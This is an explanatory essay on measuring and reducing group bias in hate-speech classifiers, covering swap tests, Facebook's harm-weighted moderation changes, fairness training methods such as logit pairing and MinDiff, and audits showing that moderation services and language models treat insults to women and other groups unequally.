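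A deeper weakness is that likelihood measures what people often write. The method can detect a stereotype only if GPT-2 picked it up in training, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues say openly that they use the model's bias. The method therefore misses newer stereotypes, such as those that blamed Asian people for COVID-19. GPT-2 also tends to rate a sentence about Taoists as less likely than one about women because "Taoists" is a rarer word, so the method will drop many reasonable comparisons with small groups.

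Testers can check more directly by asking people whether both versions should get the same label. Fryer and colleagues did this, counting "unsure" as a no. This method is slower, and the answers will reflect the raters' own biases, but the raters are judging what the tester needs to know.

Another risk of using a language model to decide which group terms matter is that it may treat groups differently where the rule does not. Wang and Song gave four recent language models the 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for every group. One of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

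The models' explanations suggest why. The models tended to describe a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, and to call the same sentence about another group an attack on that group. Hy4 Preview did this in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but their verdicts clearly differed. Giving them a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not remove the difference.

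Meta allows certain curses aimed at a gender in the context of a romantic break-up, but nothing in the test sentences suggests a break-up, and HateCheck's definition makes no such exception. This weakens one possible defense of the distinction, that an insult to a whole gender is sometimes about one person. The seven groups don't include men, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models protect women less than men.

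### Should greater harm change the verdict?

Facebook (2018) published notes from its discussion of whether to treat gender differently from other characteristics. People in its research considered "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", though Facebook removed both as attacks based on gender. One option was to protect gender only against the most serious class of attack. This rule would have applied equally to men and women, but Facebook's data showed that it would remove more attacks on men than on women. Phrases such as "Men are trash" counted as dehumanizing and fell into the most serious class, while women more often received insults from the milder classes.

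The working group recommended keeping the policy unchanged, partly because moderators found it hard to distinguish attacks on transgender people from other attacks on gender. Many women's groups also preferred equal rules because they feared a backlash against special protection for women.

The case for unequal verdicts is easiest to see as arithmetic. Corbett-Davies and Goel set the threshold by how harmful each kind of mistake is, and that harm may depend on the target. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, h the harm of leaving a hateful post up and c the harm of removing an acceptable one. The platform should remove the post when

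p > c/(c + h)

Suppose wrongly removing a post that isn't hateful does harm of 1. If a hateful post about men also does harm of 1, the platform should remove posts about men when the probability that they are hateful is above 50%. If a hateful post about gay people does harm of 3, the threshold for posts about gay people is 25%. The platform then fails the swap test on purpose, and the difference between the thresholds comes entirely from choosing 3 rather than 1.

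Facebook put a version of this into practice in 2020. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, reported from internal documents that the company had scored types of attack by their perceived harm. Its software now prioritized removing "Gay people are disgusting" over "Men are pigs". Facebook also stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day.

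Those comments still broke Facebook's rules, and users could still report them. Each one the software left up was therefore a false negative, so the change worked against equal error rates as well as the swap test. But the change also benefited the people the old system was meant to protect. Black users had complained for years that Facebook deleted their posts about racism, and some had started writing "wipipo" instead of "white" to avoid the filter.

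According to a later Washington Post investigation, republished by the Press Herald, the project's researchers had proposed a much larger change. The software would automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQIA people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and the researchers hoped to add more groups later. Executives rejected the proposal in February 2020 and approved only the change for white people, men and Americans.

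The executives objected that the plan protected a few groups and left out others. The software would no longer have automatically deleted attacks on women or Mexicans. Facebook's spokesman later defended the decision by saying it avoided a drop in such removals, a statement also reported in Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021). The executives may have had other motives, since a document prepared for one of them warned that "conservative partners" might object, but their objection to the list of protected groups has force regardless.

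The company's survey shows how hard it is to draw up such a list. More than 10,000 users rated 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten they rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three attacked women, Mexicans and white people, none of whom were on the researchers' list. A second source supported the list more clearly, because 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews. Someone still had to decide how much weight to give each source and where the list should end.

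Platforms can reverse their decisions about which claims to ban. In January 2025, Meta began to allow claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the change a tactic to earn favor. As written, the exception also covers straight people, so swapping "gay" for "straight" would not change the verdict, but in practice gay and transgender people are the ones who face this accusation. Meta has also dropped "disgusting" from its list of banned expressions, although the policy's introduction still bans expressions of disgust. In 2020, "Gay people are disgusting" was an example of what its software should remove first.

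In the same investigation, David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, answered the objection by arguing that Facebook had already put its "thumb on the scale" when its software protected white users more than Black users. According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of contempt, disgust and claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men. Giving every group equal weight did not protect them equally, because the software was good at finding common, mild insults such as "men are pigs" and bad at finding rarer, more vicious ones.

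This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a platform can avoid the choice by ignoring which group a post targets, but it doesn't show that the five-group list was right. Facebook could have dealt with part of the problem, the most vicious posts, without ranking groups. It could have ranked attacks by their content instead, so that a call to shoot people at the border came before "men are pigs" whichever group each one targeted.

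The survey can't show how much of the difference in severity came from the target, because the posts differed in content too. To measure that, researchers would have to run a swap test on people. They would show them the same sentence about different groups and compare how severe they think it is, or how much it hurts those it names. Facebook's comparison of "boys are gross" with "the trans community is gross" comes close to such a test. This evidence would give the number 3 in the arithmetic some basis, though a platform would still have to choose whose ratings to count.

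Letting outsiders see the ranking would also help. Nothing in Facebook's written rules showed that its software had stopped deleting some attacks, and the civil rights auditors it had hired say the company never told them the details of its research. The public learned about the software change and the research from leaked documents.

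## What happens when a classifier is trained to ignore group terms

Facebook changed its software to treat attacks on different groups differently. Researchers have more often tried the opposite, training a classifier so that group terms affect its scores as little as possible. Garg and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Blindness is a method that replaces every group term on a list with the same placeholder word, both in the training comments and in each new comment the classifier scores. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become the same text, so they get the same score. The placeholder still shows that a comment mentions a group, but not which one.

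Augmentation adds copies of the training examples with the group term swapped and gives each copy the original's label. If raters marked "My neighbor is gay" as acceptable, the classifier also trains on "My neighbor is Muslim" with that label. This makes the group term less useful for predicting the label, though the classifier may still score the two sentences differently. The copied label is wrong for asymmetric pairs, as when "That's so straight" gets the toxic label of "That's so gay".

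Logit pairing adds a penalty for unequal scores. Training a classifier means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures only how far the scores are from the labels. Logit pairing changes the loss to

loss = sum of J(f(x), y) + λ × sum of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss for a comment x with label y, and x′ is a randomly chosen swapped version of x. The classifier calculates the logit g(x), then converts it to a score between 0 and 1 using f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). The developer picks λ, which sets how much equal treatment counts compared with matching the labels.

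For example, scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, which are 7.78 apart. The ordinary loss for giving an acceptable comment a score of 0.98 is 3.91. With λ = 0.05, the penalty adds 0.39, so the classifier can keep unequal scores where they help it match the labels. With λ = 5, the penalty adds 38.9, about ten times the ordinary loss, so training removes nearly all the difference even if that causes mistakes.

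### What the original experiment found

Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks of a type now long outdated on about 160,000 labeled Wikipedia comments. They used 35 of their 50 group terms in training and held back the other 15 to test whether the methods worked on new terms. They trained each version of the classifier ten times and averaged the results. They measured fairness on a private collection of comments from another forum, where group terms were more common.

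The last two columns of the table give the average difference between two terms' error rates. (The paper reports true negative and true positive rates, but the differences are the same.)

| Training | Swap gap, acceptable comments | Swap gap, toxic comments | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
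| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Weak pairing (λ = 0.05) | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Strong pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Blindness and strong pairing almost eliminated the swap gap and halved the difference in false positive rates between groups, so they treated the writers of acceptable comments more equally. However, they increased the difference in false negative rates by more than a third, which made the treatment of targets of abuse less equal.

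Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every version. But Garg and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia comments, where group terms are rarer, so a classifier could get worse at judging comments about groups without much effect on the AUC.

Asymmetric pairs account for 27 of the 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught but the strongly paired one missed. The strongly paired classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one missed, none of which had an asymmetric pair.

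Asymmetric pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the other 56 losses still outnumber the gains. Strong pairing also lowered the scores of group terms in general, to an average of only 0.12 for a term on its own. An abusive comment that had passed the threshold partly because it contained "gay" could now fall below it, even if the same abuse would be just as bad against anyone else. The losses were presumably greatest for the groups whose names had raised scores the most, which would explain why the false negative rates moved further apart.

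Weak pairing was the only method that improved all four figures. However, the difference in false negative rates fell only from 0.082 to 0.078, and Garg and colleagues give no margins of error. Such differences can vary a lot by chance. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained the same language model several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Its accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the difference in error rates between comments that mention religion and comments that don't ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

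### Equal scores for "gay" and "straight"

The scores for "Some people are ___" show how differently two methods can pass the same test.

| Training | Score with "gay" | Score with "straight" | Score with "Christian" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Strong pairing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary classifier wrongly flags only the sentence about gay people. The blind classifier also wrongly flags the sentence about straight people, so it passes the swap test for these two terms by making an extra mistake. The placeholder replaced all the listed terms, including those that often appeared in toxic comments, so it probably picked up some of their association with toxicity. Strong pairing works much better here because both sentences score well below the threshold.

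Blindness did not hide "Christian", which was one of the terms held back from training, so replacing "gay" with "Christian" still lowers the blind classifier's score by 0.45. Across all the held-back terms, the swap gap on acceptable comments was 0.091 with ordinary training, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with strong pairing. Strong pairing reduced the gap by 99% for terms it had trained on but by only 16% for the held-back terms. A developer would therefore have to keep extending the list as people invent words for groups, such as "wipipo".

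Developers can try logit pairing without writing the method themselves. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, has a tutorial that pairs each comment with a copy that has the gendered terms deleted. Before this training, deleting the terms changed the classifier's verdict on about 13% of comments that mention women and 14% of those that mention men, compared with 1.3% and 1.4% afterwards. The tutorial warns developers to leave slurs off the list of terms to delete, because a comment with a slur should score higher than the same comment without it.

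### Can training spare the asymmetric pairs?

One way to try to protect useful distinctions is to apply the penalty only to acceptable comments, which rarely have asymmetric pairs. When Garg and colleagues did this with λ = 1, the swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

The cause is how the classifier represents words. It stores each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. After ordinary training, the average similarity between two group terms was 0.25. Strong pairing raised it to 0.87, or to 0.81 when applied only to acceptable comments. Once the classifier stores "gay" and "straight" in almost the same way, it has little basis for distinguishing "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". This may also explain why Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' method, which paired only selected swaps, shrank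 the gap on stereotyped sentences that it was meant to preserve.

### A replication and a Dutch study

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment at Carleton College, testing fairness on the public Civil Comments dataset. They found the same general pattern, but strong pairing caused a much larger loss of correct flags. It reduced the swap gap for held-back terms from 0.175 to 0.035, which looks far better than the original result, but the classifier achieved this by labeling most comments non-toxic.

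Augmentation worked better for Zeng and colleagues than in the original experiment, reducing the swap gap on acceptable comments from 0.064 to 0.024. They added every possible swapped copy, which meant 34 copies for a comment with one group term. When they added one random copy per comment, the gap fell only to 0.056. Garg and colleagues don't specify how many copies they added, so a small number could explain their weak result.

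*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* tested augmentation on BERTje, a Dutch language model. The researchers started with 2,649 social media posts that contained at least one of 85 group terms. They generated swapped copies with four methods: two prompted a language model, one used a dictionary, and one used GPT-2 to keep only swaps at least as likely as the original. They then put the 85 terms into 17 toxic and 17 non-toxic templates.

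All four methods were meant to make the model treat groups alike. They nearly eliminated the swap gap on the non-toxic templates, reducing it from 0.36 to between 0.001 and 0.011. But on the toxic templates, which include phrases such as "destroy [identity term]", the gap rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32.

The researchers suspect that unrealistic copies, such as "coming out as young", confused the model. Another possible cause is that retraining made the model less likely to flag posts in general. The original model recognized 91% of offensive posts but only 72% of appropriate ones, while the retrained versions recognized 80% to 81% of offensive posts and 81% to 84% of appropriate ones. If a model flags almost every toxic template, its miss rates can differ only slightly between groups, but the differences can grow once it misses more.

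Augmentation also brought the error rates for different group categories, such as religion and nationality, closer together. The equalized odds difference, which measures the largest such gap, fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36, depending on the method. The GPT-2 method did best, but it produced 49,104 copies, more than twice as many as any other method, so the extra training data may explain part of its advantage.

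### Mistakes that remain after the terms are gone

The Dutch result suggests that training on swaps can make error rates more equal when the group terms themselves cause many of the mistakes, but it can't be expected to help when the mistakes have other causes. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, tested this with a program that guesses people's occupations from online biographies. The program gave each word a weight for each occupation, so they could effectively delete gendered words by setting their weights to zero.

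The swap gap became exactly zero, but for most occupations the program still recognized men and women at different rates, because other words in the biographies also differed by gender. For some occupations, including pastor and DJ, language models trained for the same task favored one gender when measured by the swap gap and the other when measured by recognition rates.

Training on swaps can also make error rates less equal. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. They trained a classifier to detect blond hair, with a penalty for giving a photo and its edited version different answers. The share of answers that changed with the edit fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest difference in error rates between the sexes rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

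They explain that the edit changes features such as beards and jawlines but not hair length, so a program can pass the test while relying on hair length, which is strongly linked to sex in the photos. Similarly, a text classifier can pass a test that swaps group terms while relying on the word "mosque", which is linked to Muslims.

### Training for equal error rates

MinDiff, a method developed at Google, targets error rates directly. It leaves the text unchanged and adds a penalty when the acceptable texts of two groups get different ranges of scores:

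loss = sum of J(f(x), y) + λ × D(scores of acceptable texts about A, scores of acceptable texts about B)

In *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019), Prost, Qian and colleagues calculate D from how close pairs of scores are. The closeness of two scores s and t is e^(−(s − t)²/0.01), which is 1 when they are equal and falls quickly as they move apart. D is the average closeness within A, plus the average closeness within B, minus twice the average closeness between A and B.

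Suppose every acceptable text about A scores 0.2 and every acceptable text about B scores 0.4. The closeness is 1 within each group and 0.018 between them, so D is 1.96. D would be 0.44 if the scores for B fell to 0.25, and zero if they fell to 0.2. When both groups' acceptable texts have the same distribution of scores, the groups have the same false positive rate at any threshold. A developer can equalize false negative rates by comparing toxic texts instead.

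An earlier version of MinDiff penalized only the correlation between group and score, which can miss differences in the shape of the two groups' score distributions. In a classifier that Google was already using, the protected group's false positive rate (the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged) was 5.22 times the majority's with the earlier version and still 2.82 times with the new one. *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) reports that by 2020 Google had used MinDiff in several classifiers that moderate content.

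MinDiff's effect on the swap test depends on why the scores differ. If acceptable comments about gay people score too high because of the word "gay", the classifier can rely less on that word, which reduces both the penalty and the swap gap. But if acceptable posts about A score higher because more of them are heated, ignoring the group term won't reduce the difference. The classifier could ignore heated language and miss more abuse, or it could score heated posts lower when they mention A. If it subtracts 0.2 from those posts, their swap gap could rise from zero to 0.2. Prost and colleagues did not measure swap gaps, so their results don't show which of these happened.

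Asking a language model to be fair is a poor substitute for this training. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that PaLM 2, a language model since replaced, wrongly flagged comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as comments about Christians, and comments about Jews 1.48 times as often. Adding "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision" to the prompt, or a version that named the group, did little to close the gap. The model judges one comment at a time, so it can't check whether its error rates over many comments are equal across groups. MinDiff worked best, but it required access to the model's internal values.

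Outsiders can't train a model like GPT-4o in this way, but they can train a small classifier on its answers. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) asked language models how likely each comment was to be toxic and which religions it mentioned. They then trained a small classifier to combine the answers, aiming for equal false positive rates across five religions. Because religion is one of its inputs, this classifier could easily fail a swap test. But leaving out the answers about religion did not make the results worse on these comments, so error rates could be made more equal without that information.

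### Separate thresholds

Hardt and colleagues' separate thresholds for each group require no retraining and leave the scores unchanged. A tester who measures only the swap gap in scores will therefore miss the unequal treatment. Finding it requires comparing verdicts instead.

Prost and Beutel explain that setting a separate threshold for each group of users is often impractical, because many users don't disclose their group and privacy rules limit what a company can do with the information. MinDiff needs group labels for only some of the training examples, and none once the classifier is in use.

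If a post's group is defined as the one it mentions, a program can look for group terms, but it also needs a rule for posts that mention several groups. In the test set that Baldini and colleagues used, 40% of the comments about men were also about women. Writers could also exploit the thresholds. If the threshold is 0.8 for posts that mention Muslims and 0.7 for other posts, someone whose abusive post scores 0.75 might get it through by adding the word "Muslim".

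Baldini and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using one adjustment for all comments that mention any religion. It changed a finished classifier's scores, not just its threshold. The largest difference in error rates between these comments and the rest fell from 0.18 to 0.08. The difference between comments about Muslims and all others fell from 0.20 to 0.11, but for comments about Jews it stayed at 0.06. The same adjustment applies when "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians", so the method treats religions alike in that respect, but replacing "Muslims" with "chess players" changes the adjustment and may change the verdict.

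In tests on biographies, Chen and colleagues found that training on swapped copies alone did little to equalize how often the model recognized men and women in each occupation. They got the best overall results on both measures by combining swap-based training with methods aimed at group differences.

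## What swap audits of working moderation systems have found

Researchers built most of the classifiers in those training experiments themselves. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial system, but they can send it the same sentence with different group terms and compare the results. Three audits published between 2023 and 2026 did this on a large scale.

### Insults to women and men in 2023

Rozado (2023) tested the moderation service that OpenAI was running in January 2023. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published his report, *Danger in the Machine*. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 derogatory sentences for each of nearly 80 group terms, and recorded the service's hate score for each sentence.

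Sentences about women scored higher on average than the same sentences about men. The gender named in the sentence accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, which puts the averages about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the difference doesn't depend on one particular wording.

He analyzed the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, although each sentence about women had an exact counterpart about men. Subtracting the scores pair by pair would have shown how many sentences the swap affected. He also describes how often the service flagged each group's sentences, but his charts show average scores, which don't show how many verdicts changed.

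Insults to disabled, Black and gay people had the highest average scores, and insults to Republicans and wealthy people had the lowest. Rozado concludes that the service mostly protected groups that people on the left see as disadvantaged. He mentions as exceptions that the service did not especially protect old, poor or less educated people, and that it scored insults to Democrats higher than insults to Republicans, though few people consider Democrats disadvantaged.

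OpenAI's rules explain part of this ranking. Its current definition of hate, which Chance and Chang (2026) quote in *Policy Over Purpose*, lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. It doesn't list politics, wealth, age or education, so insults to Republicans or poor people should get low hate scores under this definition. But the definition can't explain why scores differ between women and men, since gender includes both groups, or between Democrats and Republicans, since politics isn't on the list.

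Some of the ranking seems to reflect the words used for groups more than the groups themselves. "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" nineteenth. "Non-disabled" came just below "women" and above "Native Americans", which is hard to explain as a ranking by disadvantage, but the system may have learned to associate the word "disabled" with abuse.

### Unequal treatment or a learned difference

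Rozado sees the results as unequal treatment, which he calls a slippery slope and, in most cases, contrary to the values of liberal democracies. Alternatively, the model may have learned the difference from its training examples, without anyone at OpenAI deciding to protect women more than men.

OpenAI's own paper on the system, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), supports the second explanation. It reports that the models might wrongly label the phrase "all immigrants" as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 broke the rules, so the phrase itself had become a sign of hate. An earlier version gave the words "black women" alone a high hate score. Markov and colleagues also warn that the word "gay" may raise the score, which they attribute to social bias in text from the internet. If that text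 contains more abuse of women than of men, the same process could explain Rozado's result.

OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem is another possible cause. The company added 69,000 artificial examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labeled an example hateful if a demographic group filled the blank, and safe if an object such as "black blanket" did, to teach the model that neither the group nor the insult is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. But Rozado's test sentences have nearly the same form. If OpenAI often filled the blank with "women" and rarely with "men", these examples would have taught the model that insults to women are hateful without teaching it the same about men.

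Different evidence would support each explanation:

| What to check | What it could show |
| --- | --- |
| Raters' labels for matching sentences about women and men | If the labels differ, the raters or their instructions are a likely cause |
| The groups named in the 69,000 added examples | If women appear far more often than men, the repair is a likely cause |
| Scores for harmless sentences about women and men | If women score higher here too, the model treats the word itself as a sign of abuse |
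| Labeled real posts with the same score | If equal shares are hateful for both sexes, the scores reflect a real difference in how often such posts are hateful |

Strong evidence that the system learned the difference would not make the unequal scores correct. OpenAI labeled its own examples as hateful when they attributed a bad trait to a demographic group. By that standard, a service that allows "Men are selfish" has missed a violation, whatever the cause. A company might deliberately protect women more because it thinks attacks on them do more harm, but OpenAI's definition doesn't make that distinction.

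Rozado's main test used only derogatory sentences, so it doesn't show whether the service also wrongly flagged harmless sentences about women more often. OpenAI has since replaced the model he tested.

### Seven systems, 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 group terms and a phrase such as "are criminals". Most also had an ending, which in the hateful sentences ranged from a vague call to act to a call for extermination. About 960,000 sentences were meant to be hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral.

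The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The chat models rated how hateful a sentence was from 1 to 10, while the moderation services gave a confidence score for whether it broke a rule. A score of 0.6 therefore means different things in different systems, and Mistral's higher average doesn't mean that its service detected nearly twice as much hate.

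Comparing two groups within one system avoids this problem. The published averages for "Christians" and "woke people" come from the same set of hateful phrases:

| System | Christians | Woke people | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
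| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

OpenAI's service has by far the largest difference, but it may be following its rule, which covers religion but not political views. A platform that wants to protect both groups equally would come closer with Mistral's service. When a platform chooses a service, it is also partly choosing a rule, even if it never writes that rule down.

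Fasching and Lelkes also averaged the scores by category. Sexual orientation had the highest average, 0.822, followed by race at 0.786 and gender at 0.769. Groups defined by education averaged 0.557, and interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.500. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that the systems recognize hate against traditionally protected groups more readily. But five of the eight terms for sexual orientation appear to be slurs, as do six of the nine for gender. A slur makes a sentence more hateful whichever group it names, so these averages mix the effect of the group with the effect of the word.

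### A threshold that moves with the group

The chat models gave each sentence a rating and a separate verdict on whether to flag it. To see how the two were related, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a curve for each group:

P(flag) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

Here s is the rating, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's decisions. The decision boundary, s = −a/b, is the rating at which the model is equally likely to flag or pass a sentence.

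This boundary differed between groups. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and around 0.5 for sentences about Asians, so a sentence rated 0.45 would probably be flagged if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. As with separate thresholds, comparing only the ratings would miss this difference.

The most extreme boundaries are harder to interpret. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost every sentence containing one anti-Black slur, which put their boundaries for it near zero and left very few unflagged sentences to estimate them from. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences containing slurs, so its boundaries for those terms depend on the sentences it did rate.

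OpenAI's moderation service appeared to use one fixed threshold of about 0.40 for every group, and Mistral's appeared to use one of 0.629. With a fixed threshold, any unequal treatment must come from the scores, so an ordinary swap test can find it.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

Some of the positive sentences contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was against Black people, Claude treated it as hateful despite the compliment, with average scores between 0.855 and 0.998. OpenAI's moderation service gave more weight to the compliment, and its average scores were between 0.018 and 0.142, well below its threshold.

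Either could be right, depending on who is speaking. The template doesn't identify the speaker, so the test shows how each system handles that uncertainty but not which system is more accurate.

Some of the positive sentences without slurs are harmful too. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists, and Fasching and Lelkes count these as false positives. OpenAI's service scored the same kind of praise at 0.03 or below. Many people would want a platform to remove "All KKK members are great people", so that sentence and the same sentence about blind people form an asymmetric pair.

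The hateful set has the opposite problem. The design combines every group with every phrase, so the set includes "Some men are violent", which is true, and "All Nazis are evil". A system that gives these sentences low scores may be judging them well. The audit is strong evidence that the systems disagree. Rewording the prompt barely changed each chat model's answers on a sample of 1,000 sentences, so the disagreement is not just an effect of the prompt. To find out which systems are right, the researchers would need to compare the results with human judgments, which they are now doing, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

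### Counting errors on identical sentences

Wang and Song avoided many of these problems by using already labeled sentences from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It has 3,728 short test cases divided among 29 functional tests, each for one kind of text, such as threats, misspelled insults or replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The cases cover women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

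Of the 421 templates with identical wording for all seven groups, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026, Wang and Song asked four language models to label every version and give a short reason. They then calculated each group's excess error:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) × sum over all templates t of [e_tg − (1/6) × sum of e_th over the other six groups h]

Here T is the set of templates, |T| is their number, and e_tg is 1 if the model misclassifies the version of template t about group g and 0 otherwise. For each template, the formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for group g, then averages these differences across templates. Hateful templates give the excess false negative rate, and non-hateful templates give the excess false positive rate.

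Suppose there are ten hateful templates. A model misses only the version about women in the first, misses the versions about women and immigrants in the second, misses all seven versions of the third, and makes no other mistakes. For women, the first template contributes 1, the second contributes 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and the third contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The total is 1.83, and dividing it by the ten templates gives an excess for women of 18.3 percentage points. The third template adds nothing because it is equally hard for every group. The formula therefore removes differences in difficulty, which an ordinary comparison of error rates leaves in.

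The excess false negative rates for women were:

| Model | Excess for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Templates where the model missed women but caught another group | Of these, reasons that shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 30 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 16 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 2 | 0 |

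A model's reason counted as "shifted" if it described the statement about women as personal, or as not targeting a group, while its reason for the swapped statement about another group cited protected status. For example, DeepSeek's reason described "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal disdain.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) of at least 95% on the whole of *HateCheck*. A company that checked only this figure would not have noticed the problem. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not solve it, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in their other mistakes.

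### Is "that woman" an attack on women?

One defense of the models is that "woman" is an ordinary English word for a person. "I can't stand that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex, whereas "I can't stand that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion. Some of the templates may therefore be asymmetric pairs, even though *HateCheck* labels every version the same.

This could explain some of the mistakes but not all of them. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. The models also don't consistently pass abuse aimed at individuals. All four labeled "She should be killed" hateful, although *HateCheck* counts it as non-hateful because it doesn't attack a protected group. Yet GLM passed "I really am just going to murder that woman", giving the reason that it targeted an individual, but labeled the same threat against a transgender person hate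 speech.

Wang and Song then gave the models *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Both decreases could be due to chance, though the definition may have helped a little. In most of their stated reasons, the models still treated the attacks on women as personal.

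The definition did affect Hy4's decisions about immigrants. Its list includes national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, and its explanations cited their absence from the definition. Adding the definition therefore reduced protection for immigrants without extending it to women. A developer who adds a definition to a prompt should check whether it removes protection from some groups and whether it extends protection to others.

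### Unequal treatment and unequal content

Identical wording matters when comparing false positives across groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But on the 96 templates with identical wording, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8).

The difference comes from what the other statements contain. GLM made 13 of these mistakes, a rate of 10.4%, which implies 125 statements. Eight of the 13 involved reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes for only some groups.

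| Non-hateful statements about Black people | Number | Wrongly flagged by GLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same wording for all seven groups | 96 | At most 5 |
| No identical version for every group | 29 | At least 8 |

The first row can reveal unequal treatment, since only the group term changes. The second reflects unequal content, because the test includes a kind of statement about Black people that it doesn't include about most other groups. Wang and Song say that the gaps in false positives largely vanish when the wording is identical. This slightly overstates the result for GLM, where about half the gap remains, though the interval is wide enough that the true remaining gap could be close to zero.

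Someone whose post is removed because it contains a reclaimed slur has lost an acceptable post. Equal error rates would count that loss, but the swap test leaves it out because the statement has no equivalent for another group. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Training a model to ignore the word "Black" might help with the first row, but it would not help with the second, where the right decision depends on how people use a slur among themselves.

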